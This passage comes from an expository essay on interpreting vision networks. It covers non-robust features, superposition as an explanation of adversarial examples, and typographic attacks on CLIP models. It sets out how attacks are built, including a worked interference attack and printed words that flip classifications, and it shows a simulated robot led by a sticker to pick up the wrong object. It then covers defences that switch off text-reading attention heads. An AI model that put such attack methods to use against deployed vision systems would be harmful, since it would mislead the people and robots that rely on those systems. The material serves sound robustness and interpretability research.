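Buckner suggests ways to tell the two apart. One is triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data and trusting a pattern more if it keeps appearing. Attacks that transfer between network designs provide some evidence of this kind, but those networks all learned from labelled images, so they could share an artefact of that method. The 2023 result would suggest that they do. Another test is to intervene and see what changes. Treating the migraine removes the aura but leaves the forest as it was. If changing a pattern in a protein changes how the protein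 folds, the pattern is probably not an artefact. Buckner warns that requiring this test may be too strict for some sciences.

A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Some birds have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and they see contrasts in each other's plumage that we miss. A biologist may need those contrasts to explain how the birds choose mates.

### Green, grue and patterns we would not choose

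Buckner connects this problem with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called a thing "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald found so far has been both green and grue, yet we expect emeralds found after that date to be green. Goodman found nothing in the definitions to justify this preference, since "green" can also be defined in terms of "grue". He concluded that the preference rests on habit. W. V. Quine replied that evolution has shaped us to notice similarities that were useful to our ancestors, which gives us some reason to trust those similarities.

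Non-robust features don't stand out to us in this way, but at least some support successful predictions about new photographs. Quine also expected mature sciences to gradually give up our innate sense of similarity, keeping whatever properties work best. On this view, we shouldn't reject a pattern just because people would never have thought of it. There is a better case for rejecting containments. Buckner compares them to "grue" because they are contrived mixtures, and a more reliable pattern that predicts at least as well can always replace them.

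One test of a faint pattern is whether it still predicts the class in photographs collected separately. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images. The network trained on shifted labels scored 44%, the same as on CIFAR-10, while the one trained on random labels fell from 63% to 55%. These results are encouraging, but CIFAR-10.1 was meant to resemble CIFAR-10, and a pattern could hold in both and still fail in photographs from a different kind of camera.

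### Concepts that people do not use

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. A concept counts as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. To separate sweaters from shoes, a network could use their shape or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters, which is reliable but which people don't rely on, or a background that happens to be common in the dataset. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do.

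The sweater texture is a milder case than the patterns in the relabeling experiment, because people could see it if they looked closely, and an interpreter could show them examples and name it. A pattern spread faintly over thousands of pixels may never get a name that helps anyone recognize it. "Not human" therefore covers descriptions that nobody has written yet as well as some that perhaps nobody could use.

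The usual methods favour human concepts. A method called TCAV tests whether a network uses a concept such as "red" by taking pictures with and without red, finding the direction that separates their activations, and checking whether moving along it changes the network's answer. This can provide evidence of a human concept, but it can't discover a non-human one, because the researcher has to supply the examples. Feature visualization needs no examples, but people have to interpret the result. They tend to find what they already have words for, and may overlook a texture that has more effect on the network's answer.

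Like Harding, Freiesleben says that part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and also affects the answers that depend on it. Neither condition requires the concept to have a name. Suppose a feature fires both on real dogs and on altered images of deer that the network labels "dog", and ablating it makes the network less likely to give either that label. An interpreter then has good reason to include the feature in the explanation and leave its description blank.

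## Explaining adversarial examples by overlapping features

An attack may make a dog unit fire on a photograph of a church by adding a faint pattern associated with dogs. It could also work without any such pattern if the layer stores its features in superposition, with more features than dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. These side effects are small on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can choose changes to the image whose side effects add up.

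### How one feature activates another

Suppose a layer stores its features as directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, and a picture contains feature i with strength aᵢ. The activations are h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, as before. A later unit that looks for feature j multiplies h by vⱼ entry by entry and adds up the results:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every feature i except j

The first term is the strength of feature j itself, because vⱼ · vⱼ = 1. The other terms are interference, and each multiplies the strength of another feature by its overlap with j. The overlap is zero if the two directions are at right angles. If three directions are spread evenly around a plane, any two overlap by −0.5.

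A network can tolerate this overlap because most features are absent from most pictures. Suppose a "snout" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the unit that reads it fires when the reading exceeds 0.5. If a photograph without a snout contains three of the 50 at strength 1, they add 3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the reading, and the unit does not fire. Six would make it fire. If each of the 50 occurs in 2% of photographs, independently of the rest, six or more occur together in about one photograph in 2,000.

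An attacker who raises all 50 features by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, twice the threshold. Yet the attack's size, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, is √(50 × 0.2²) = 1.41, compared with √3 = 1.73 for the harmless combination of three features in the photograph.

Raising the snout feature directly by 1.41 would have an even larger effect than interference in this example, but the best attack uses both. With N neighbours that each overlap by ε, this combined attack has √(1 + Nε²) times the effect of a direct attack of the same size. For ε = 0.1, that is 1.22 times for 50 neighbours and 3 times for 800. These figures assume the attacker can set every feature separately, which may not be possible by changing pixels.

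### Small networks with known features

Nobody has a full list of the features in a trained vision network, so nobody can calculate the whole sum for one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, instead studied small networks whose features they had chosen themselves. The input x is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero at any one time. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers and then recover it:

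h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and the constants b can act as thresholds. The output for the first feature depends on the inputs through the first row of WᵀW. That row is (1, 0, 0, 0, …) without superposition, but something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) with it, so an attacker can use the inputs for other features to influence the first feature's output.

ReLU allows a single dimension to hold two features, one as positive values and the other as negative values. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a network can recover both almost perfectly if they are rare enough.

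Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer in steps, which led the networks to store more of them. They measured superposition in features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights in W divided by m. Each stored feature adds about 1 to the sum because its direction has a length of about 1, while an ignored feature adds almost nothing. They allowed attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Gradient attacks often failed because a ReLU that outputs zero gives the attacker no gradient, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from WᵀW and used the most harmful one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

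More training data would not remove this weakness, because overlapping directions are the best solution for rare features even with unlimited data. The errors therefore don't depend on chance patterns in a small training set. However, Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis extended the experiment, using 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, varying how rare the features were in the inputs, and attacked them with a single gradient step, after adding a little noise so that there was a gradient to follow. Networks with more superposition were again more vulnerable. Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of overlap.

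Gorton and Lewis therefore also ran the experiment in reverse. They trained new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, and these networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks trained on equally rare features. In one pair they compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had also tried adversarial training, but they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input's length to eliminate superposition.

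The number of features per dimension only partly determines vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis found that vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In such a pair, each feature interferes only with its opposite, and the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it when the opposite is absent. The adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

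### Counting features in ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis also examined several versions of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. They could not directly change the superposition in these networks, so they could test only whether adversarial training affects it. They trained SAEs with the same number of active features on four stages of each network and compared their reconstruction errors. The errors decreased as the networks' robustness increased.

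Gorton and Lewis reason that an SAE rebuilds activations less accurately when they mix more features. But this reconstruction error is only a proxy for superposition. If adversarial training confined a layer's activations to 50 of its 500 dimensions, an SAE might rebuild them more accurately even if the features overlapped more within those 50. Gorton and Lewis could think of nothing besides reduced superposition that would lower the error, but Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested the alternatives.

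If attacks work through interference, they should also activate many features at once. The table shows the number of active SAE features, averaged over 100,000 images per condition.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Unaltered | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

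In the last stage, PGD nearly triples the number of active features, while the one-step attack hardly changes it. An error may not require such a large increase, since the one-step attack also made the network classify the panda as a gibbon. PGD can also keep raising the loss after the answer has changed, and some of the 351 features may have become active only then. To find out which features matter, a researcher would have to ablate them and see whether the answer changes back.

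An SAE trained only on ordinary photographs might also misdescribe attacked ones. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a CLIP image encoder by replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. The model had misclassified every attacked image they used. With the reconstruction, it classified only 1% to 2% of them correctly at layers 2, 5 and 8, and 11% at layer 11. However, the layer 11 reconstruction also caused errors on 14% of the unaltered images that the model had classified correctly. The SAE's features are therefore usually enough to reproduce the error.

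### The best attack on a small classifier

Stevinson and colleagues did not need an SAE in their main experiments because they studied the final layer, where the weights w_c for class c serve as that class's direction. When the layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes, these directions have to overlap.

The researchers began with an artificial task. The input is a list of numbers, each counting as evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. They can recompute the correct answer after an attack and disregard any attack that changes it. The network has two linear steps, h = Ex and z_c = w_c · h.

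Suppose an attacker wants to move the answer from class s to class t by adding a change δ of limited length. The lead of t over s changes by

(w_t − w_s) · Eδ = δ · Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The right-hand side is the product of δ with a fixed list of numbers. For a given length of δ, such a product is largest when the two point the same way, so the best attack is proportional to Eᵀ(w_t − w_s). In the trained networks, the evidence for class i enters along nearly the same direction that the output uses to read it. The best change to that evidence is therefore proportional to

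w_i · (w_t − w_s)

If all the directions are at right angles, the product wₖ · (wₜ − wₛ) is zero for every class k except s and t. If directions overlap, it can be nonzero for other classes too. Suppose three classes share a plane, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and an attacker wants to move the answer from class 1 to class 2. If w₃ = (0.71, 0.71), the product for class 3 is 0, and the attack doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If w₃ = (0.71, −0.71), the product is −1.41, which is larger in size than the −1 and +1 for classes 1 and 2. The attacker should then focus mostly on removing evidence for class 3, even though it is neither the original answer nor the target.

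Attacks found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best attack according to the formula, while random changes had a similarity of about 0. This agreement is limited evidence for interference because the formula holds for any linear network, with or without overlap. Shi and colleagues note that the formula can't by itself establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

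Better evidence comes from experiments that changed the overlap. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes no longer affected the evidence for that class. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured how often the network classified inputs correctly under attack.

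| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With one class per dimension, no attack succeeded, but the figures are still below 100% because they reflect ordinary mistakes and probably attacks that changed which answer was correct. Adding classes increases the overlap but also makes the task harder, which may explain some of the decline at higher ratios.

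### Why an attack on one network fools another

If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, every overlap is the same. The best attack is then the same too, because the rotation Q cancels out:

(QE)ᵀ(Qw_t − Qw_s) = EᵀQᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

On this account, an attack transfers when two networks have arranged their features similarly. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying which inputs tended to occur together, because networks learn to keep apart features that often occur in the same picture. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to occur together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

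The 5% result is relevant to comparing this account with the one based on faint patterns, because attacks rarely transferred between these networks even though they had learned the same task from the same kind of data.

### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

To see whether the same thing happens with photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they measured how much the pixel changes raised or lowered each class score and compared this with the prediction from the overlaps, w_c · (w_t − w_s). They left out classes s and t because the attacker aims at those directly. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score, as predicted from the overlaps. The table gives the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

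| Dimensions in the narrow layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between classes, ignoring sign | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between prediction and attack | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on unaltered photographs | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy with blur, noise and similar damage | 50.2% | 66.5% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

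Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. If a small attack moves the last layer's activations by Δh, the score of class c changes by w_c · Δh, where w_c is the class's weight vector. The prediction must then match whenever Δh points roughly along w_t − w_s, and in two dimensions there are few other directions. The correlation shows how attacks move the activations, but it doesn't show that overlap makes the network vulnerable.

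The last row is harder to explain by overlap in this layer. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap by four-fifths, but accuracy under PGD rose by only about two percentage points. In the artificial task, removing the overlap had removed the attacks. Stevinson and colleagues conclude from these figures that the vulnerability isn't a general effect of having too little capacity, because accuracy on damaged photographs rises and falls with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under attack does not. That seems right, but the main weakness of these transformers must come from something other than overlap between classes in the last layer. It could still be overlap in earlier layers, where nobody knows the features.

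A layer can also be narrow in effect without being designed that way. In transformers without the added layer, 29 of the 384 dimensions held 95% of the variation. Strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced this to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change, and in a given network that weakness may not come from superposition.

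### Robust networks with more features

If overlap causes vulnerability, adversarial training might be expected to reduce superposition wherever it makes a network more robust. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a count of "effective features". They trained an SAE on a layer and calculated pᵢ, the share of the SAE's total activation that belongs to feature i. The count is

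F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. If one feature has a 97% share and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2, so features that rarely fire add little. Dividing F by the number of units gives the measure of superposition.

Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in some networks and lowered it in others. On simple image sets, it raised the number by as much as a factor of two with two classes and cut it by up to 60% with ten. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the late layers grew up to fourfold. The late increase disappeared when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while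 one without it has to drop features.

These results refute the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They don't necessarily contradict Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 results, since ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and may leave the same network with no spare capacity. The two studies also used different proxies for superposition. F measures how many features share the activation, but not the angles between them, so a robust network could store more features in an arrangement that is less vulnerable to attack. Bereska and colleagues warn that the count depends on the SAE's settings and is mainly useful for comparing networks when those settings are the same. They leave open whether superposition causes vulnerability.

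The results also complicate a popular explanation of why adversarially trained networks are often easier to interpret. Elhage and colleagues suggested that such networks give up superposition, so each unit would represent fewer features. That can't be the whole reason if some of these networks gain features.

### Deep and narrow, or shallow and wide

Another objection is that deep, narrow networks can be more robust than shallow, wide ones. If narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks for *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, and among those that needed the same amount of computation, the deep, narrow ones were more robust.

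Earlier work suggests the same. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), a deeper, narrower network was about one percentage point more accurate under attack than a shallower, wider one that took about as long to train. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that narrowing the last stage of a network could make it more robust, but narrowing either of the first two stages made it less robust.

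Supporters of the interference account can reply that narrow layers needn't have more superposition. If two networks learn the same features and have the same total number of units, the deeper one may spread its features over more layers. The critic can answer that each layer still has to pass on all the information about the picture that later layers need, and a narrow layer has fewer units to carry it.

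Neither side can settle the dispute from width alone. The networks in Huang and colleagues' comparison had all gone through adversarial training, which can itself change the overlap between features. Their result shows which network shapes benefit most from this training, and it may not hold for ordinary networks. The objection does show that an interpreter can't estimate the danger from interference by counting a layer's units.

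### Overlaps and faint patterns compared

Ilyas and colleagues attributed attacks to faint patterns in the photographs, while the interference account attributes them to how a network arranges its features. If each account were meant to explain every attack, their predictions would differ in two of these four cases.

| | Enough dimensions for every feature | Too few dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| No faint pattern in the data | Neither predicts successful attacks | Only interference predicts them |
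| A faint pattern that predicts the class | Only the pattern account predicts them | Both predict them |

Each disputed case already has an example. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, every input explicitly counted as evidence for a class, and attacks succeeded once the network had too few dimensions. The program described earlier, which tells dogs from cats by 3,072 slightly shifted colour values, has only one feature, so no other feature can interfere with it. Yet a tiny change to each value reverses most of its answers. Neither account therefore covers every attack, and how much each contributes in a real network remains unknown.

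The causes can also combine, because a faint pattern may itself be one of the features that overlap with "dog". Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern could be robust in a network where its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide between the classes, and fragile in one where it interferes with them.

Overlaps peculiar to one network can easily explain Nakkiran's attacks, which fool that network but give a new one nothing to learn from. The relabeling experiment is harder to explain this way. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. For this to help the new network recognize real dogs, the features that the attack strengthens must also tend to occur in photographs of dogs. But then the attack has added a pattern that predicts "dog", as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, and overlap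 explains only why the first network was so sensitive to that pattern.

Researchers could compare these explanations by testing whether attacks made for one network also fool others. They could fix the class directions in the last layer before training, giving some networks the same overlaps and others different ones, and then train them all on the same photographs. If shared overlaps matter, attacks should transfer better between networks with the same directions, whereas the choice of directions should make little difference if attacks transfer because the networks have learned the same patterns. Finding no difference would not rule out a role for overlaps in earlier layers, which the networks could still arrange freely.

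An easier version of this experiment could use networks that Stevinson and colleagues have already described. They took a vision transformer trained on millions of photographs and trained it further on CIFAR-10 with a narrow last layer. The resulting network made almost no mistakes, and the order of the classes in its last layer varied at random between training runs. Attacks should transfer poorly between these runs if they work because of the last layer's overlaps, and well if they work because of shared patterns.

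### Keeping the description and explaining the error

If interference makes the dog unit fire on an adversarially altered picture of a church, "dog" can still be the description of that unit. The picture need not contain even a faint pattern associated with dogs. Adding "or fifty other things, each very slightly present" to the description would confuse what the feature represents with the interference it receives from other features.

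An account of the mechanism still has to explain the error, so it must include the overlaps and the threshold that normally keeps them harmless. The overlaps are easy to miss. In the snout example, each of the 50 features contributes 0.02 to a reading of 1.0, so ablating one lowers the reading only to 0.98, and the interpreter would have to ablate 25 before the unit stopped firing. Activation patching one feature at a time would make it seem that none of them mattered.

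Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider the effects of overlapping features a central issue in moving from explaining one example to explaining a model more broadly. An explanation of one photograph can leave out any overlap that contributed nothing to the answer. But an attacker may be able to use that overlap, so an explanation meant to cover every input, including attacked ones, must include it.

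Interpreters need evidence before they blame interference for a failed description. They can estimate the overlaps from the feature directions, then use the strengths of the other features to predict the unit's reading on the attacked church. If the prediction is close, removing those features should stop the unit from firing on the church, but it should still fire on dogs. If the reading stays high after the removal, the dog feature itself is active, and a faint pattern becomes the more likely cause. This test depends on accurate feature directions, and an SAE may get them slightly wrong.

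The same calculation can help find errors on unaltered photographs. The estimate of one false firing in 2,000 assumed that the 50 features occur independently, but objects in real scenes often occur together. Training favors less overlap between features that often appear in the same picture, so interference is more likely to cause errors on combinations that were rare in the training set. An interpreter can look for these errors by listing the features that overlap most with "dog" and photographing several of the corresponding objects together, without a dog.

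## Explaining and removing errors caused by written words

Researchers still disagree about which features cause errors on adversarial examples, but they understand typographic attacks better. They have traced the errors from typographic attacks to particular units and attention heads, switched off the heads, and measured how much of the error went away.

### Units that respond to a thing and to its name

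Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), the OpenAI team that found CLIP's finance unit, described many others like it in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They mainly studied a convolutional version of CLIP. One of its units fires on photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, real spiders and a picture of the word "spider". Another fires on the colour yellow and on the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". For comparison, they show a person detector in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings or text.

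CLIP probably learned to read because reading helped it match pictures with their captions. The caption for a picture of a book cover or a shop sign often repeats words visible in the picture.

If a unit responds to an object's written name as it does to the object itself, writing that name on a different object should change the model's answer. Goh and colleagues tested this by putting handwritten labels on everyday objects. The news site The Decoder describes one result, in which the model recognized an apple as an iPod because of a note with "iPod" written on it. To measure how often such attacks work, the researchers printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. They then classified the photographs using CLIP's activations.

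| Printed word | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for units sensitive to particular text. An interpreter who had described the relevant unit only as "Siamese cats" would have had no reason to try "meow".

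The error follows from how such a unit contributes to the class score. Suppose a unit has an activation of 4 on a photograph of a bin and 5 on the word "trash", and its weight for "waste container" is 1.5. The bin adds 6.0 to the class score and the word adds 7.5. The activation doesn't show whether a bin or a word produced it, so only other units in the network can distinguish the two.

"Waste containers" would therefore be a false description of this unit. The "or" in "bins or words for rubbish" is better justified than the one in "horse or cow at night", because reading probably helped during training, so training selected the response to the word, and because the description can be used to predict new attacks. The unit fires correctly on the word. The error is treating the topic of a note as the identity of the object beside it, and this is an error only if the goal is to classify objects.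 "iPod" might be a good caption for an apple with "iPod" written on it.

The description also has to state which scripts it covers. Goh and colleagues found no case of the model connecting a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning, although Arabic or Chinese writing activated units for the corresponding geographic region.

### How often a written word misleads a model

The sticky-note photographs of Westerhoff and colleagues show how widespread the problem is. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, with 206 different words on the notes. The researchers made a control for each photograph by covering the writing with the colour of the note. Since the object, lighting and note stay the same, any difference in accuracy must come from the writing.

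Across 99 models that match images with text, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and digitally printed words by 36. Two of OpenAI's CLIP models scored only 34% and 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the object and the word, so they usually chose the word.

The training data strongly affected the scores. Ten networks of the same design, trained on different collections, scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes. An OpenAI CLIP model had selected the image-text pairs for one of these collections. The network trained on it scored 71%, while one trained on the unfiltered collection scored 89%. The CLIP model's weakness seems to have passed to the new network through the choice of data. The number of parameters had no noticeable effect.

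*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) tested what such an error could do in a simulated household robot. The robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. The researchers placed a sticker with the object's name along the robot's route, closer than the object. In 40 of 59 trials the robot picked up the wrong thing. It took the sticker 37 times, and three times it took a knife that stood in front of a partly hidden sticker. The robot stored its classification in a map of the room and acted on it later without checking again.

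These trials show how a misclassification can become a physical action, but they don't show how often this would happen to real robots. The robot's original object detector doesn't respond to written words, so Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent systems that use models like it. They also had to discard most of the 1,199 available trials because the robot usually failed even without a sticker. They suggest running the classifier again just before the robot grasps an object, but this could repeat the error if the sticker is still in view.

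### Finding the attention heads that carry text

Many CLIP models use a vision transformer, which has an extra vector called the class token alongside the vectors for the patches. Components called attention heads add information from the patches to the class token, which the model uses to produce the picture's final vector. Each head assigns weights to the patches and the class token itself, which add up to 1, and adds information from each in proportion to its weight.

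In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that bring in written words. They first printed wrong class names on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. At every layer, they trained two probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually across layers. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end.

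They then scored each head by the share of its patch attention that falls on text. They printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so they knew which patches contained it:

T = Σ (attention to text patches / attention to all patches), summed over the photographs

A head that gives 0.30 of its attention to text patches, 0.10 to other patches and 0.60 to the class token adds 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 to its score for that photograph. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average. All of these heads were in the second half of the network, and the word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers that contain them.

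A high score doesn't prove that a head contributes to the error, so Hufe and colleagues selected heads by testing them:

1. Take the next head in order of score and set its contribution to the class token to zero, together with those of the heads already selected.
2. Skip the head if accuracy on photographs with printed words doesn't improve.
3. Stop if accuracy on ordinary photographs is now at least one percentage point below the original model's.
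4. Otherwise select the head and return to step 1. Stop after ten skips in a row.

The researchers also found a way to adjust the influence of text without removing a head. The highest-scoring head in the smallest model attended more to the patches when a picture contained text. Some ordinary photographs had the same effect, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags. Without text, the head attended more to the class token, which limited what it passed on from the patches.

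In the selected heads, Hufe and colleagues set the class token's share of attention to a value α and rescaled the patches' shares to add up to 1 − α. In the example above, raising α from 0.60 to 0.90 would reduce the text patches' share from 0.30 to 0.075. Higher values of α made the attacks less effective and lower values made them more effective. This is better evidence than ablation alone, because damaging a head might weaken the attack by accident but would be unlikely to produce a consistent effect in both directions.

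The table gives results for five sizes of CLIP. An arrow separates the accuracy before and after switching off the selected heads. For comparison, the fifth column gives the results when a text detector found the printed words and a program blurred them, without changing the network. In the reading test, the model had to pick the word in a picture from a short list.

| Model | Heads switched off | Ordinary photographs | With a printed word | Word blurred instead | Reading test |
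|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% | 55.5% → 25.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% | 65.8% → 35.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% | 63.5% → 51.3% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% | 65.1% → 51.4% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% | 74.8% → 54.5% |

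On three collections of photographs with real notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 percentage points. On ordinary pictures, accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points, in a test of recognizing aircraft types. In a model that classifies skin lesions, printed words lowered accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the selected heads raised it to 81.4%.

### Splitting the heads into sparse parts

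An attention head can attend strongly to a written word but pass on other information. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore examine what each head contributes as well as where it attends in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. Their method trains its dictionary without class labels.

They train a variant of a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer in the last fifth of the network. An ordinary one could mix the outputs of several heads in a single feature. Theirs has a separate encoder for each head, so each sparse feature belongs to one head, and a shared decoder combines all the features to predict the output of the whole layer. With x₁ to xₙ for the outputs of the n heads, the features and the prediction are

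z = TopK(E₁x₁, …, Eₙxₙ),  ô = Dz

with constants left out. Liu and colleagues then use two scores to find the features that respond to text.

The clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the pictures that activate a feature most. It is high for a feature that responds to Siamese cats, since the pictures are alike, but low for one that responds to text, because product labels, book covers and watermarks have little in common besides the text.

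The text attribution score requires pictures with text added in a known place. Let aₜ be the head's attention to patch t, and gₜ the strength with which that patch's information activates the feature. The total is b = Σ aₜgₜ, and a slight increase in attention to patch t changes it in proportion to

aₜ(gₜ − b)

Suppose a head divides its attention equally between a text patch and a dog patch. If g is 4 for the text and 0 for the dog, then b is 2, and the text patch has an effect of +1 and the dog patch −1. Swapping the two values of g changes the text patch's effect to −1, although its attention stays the same. Dyslexify's attention score would therefore be the same in both cases. The text attribution score compares the average positive effect of the text patches with that of the other patches, and approaches 1 if only the text supports the feature.

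Each head's score is the average over its features. Liu and colleagues select heads with unusually low clarity or unusually high text attribution for their layer. They suppress these heads by setting α to 1, which removes everything the heads would pass from the patches to the class token. An adaptive version does this only when a head's contribution to the class token is larger than it usually is for pictures without text.

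The table shows average accuracy for five CLIP models. The last three columns show results on the collections of photographs with misleading words. The Dyslexify row comes from Liu and colleagues' rerun of that method.

| Method | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
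| Clarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Clarity, adaptive | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| Text attribution, adaptive | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Hufe and colleagues reported results of 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% for Dyslexify on the three collections, higher than in the rerun. These figures narrow the new method's lead and reverse it on PAINT, which has only 110 photographs. Selecting heads by clarity also lowered the largest model's score on ordinary photographs by 3.3 points, a loss that the adaptive version reduced to 0.4.

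Liu and colleagues criticize Dyslexify because it needs class labels and its search becomes noisier in deeper networks. They also suspect that ranking heads by attention picks up correlation rather than causation. This is a fair objection to the ranking, but Dyslexify also tests for causation by selecting a head only if switching it off improves accuracy.

Sparse features are less important for finding text heads than one might expect. Liu and colleagues switched off heads one at a time in two models and compared the effects with the heads' scores. Text attribution had rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.35 with the effects, while a similar gradient score that used no sparse features did slightly better, at 0.65 and 0.40. The features helped with the clarity score, whose correlations reached 0.71 and 0.40 but fell to 0.49 and 0.12 when the autoencoder could mix heads. The same group's earlier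 method, described in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), used no trained autoencoder. It sampled random directions in each head's output and searched for those that responded to text.

Saying that the selected heads "read words" may also be too strong. When Liu and colleagues replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes, text attribution ranked the heads in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.79 in the two models. The score therefore identifies heads that respond to the look of writing, whether or not it means anything. In the smaller model, even a plain border identified the useful heads almost as well as words did.

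### What suppression destroys

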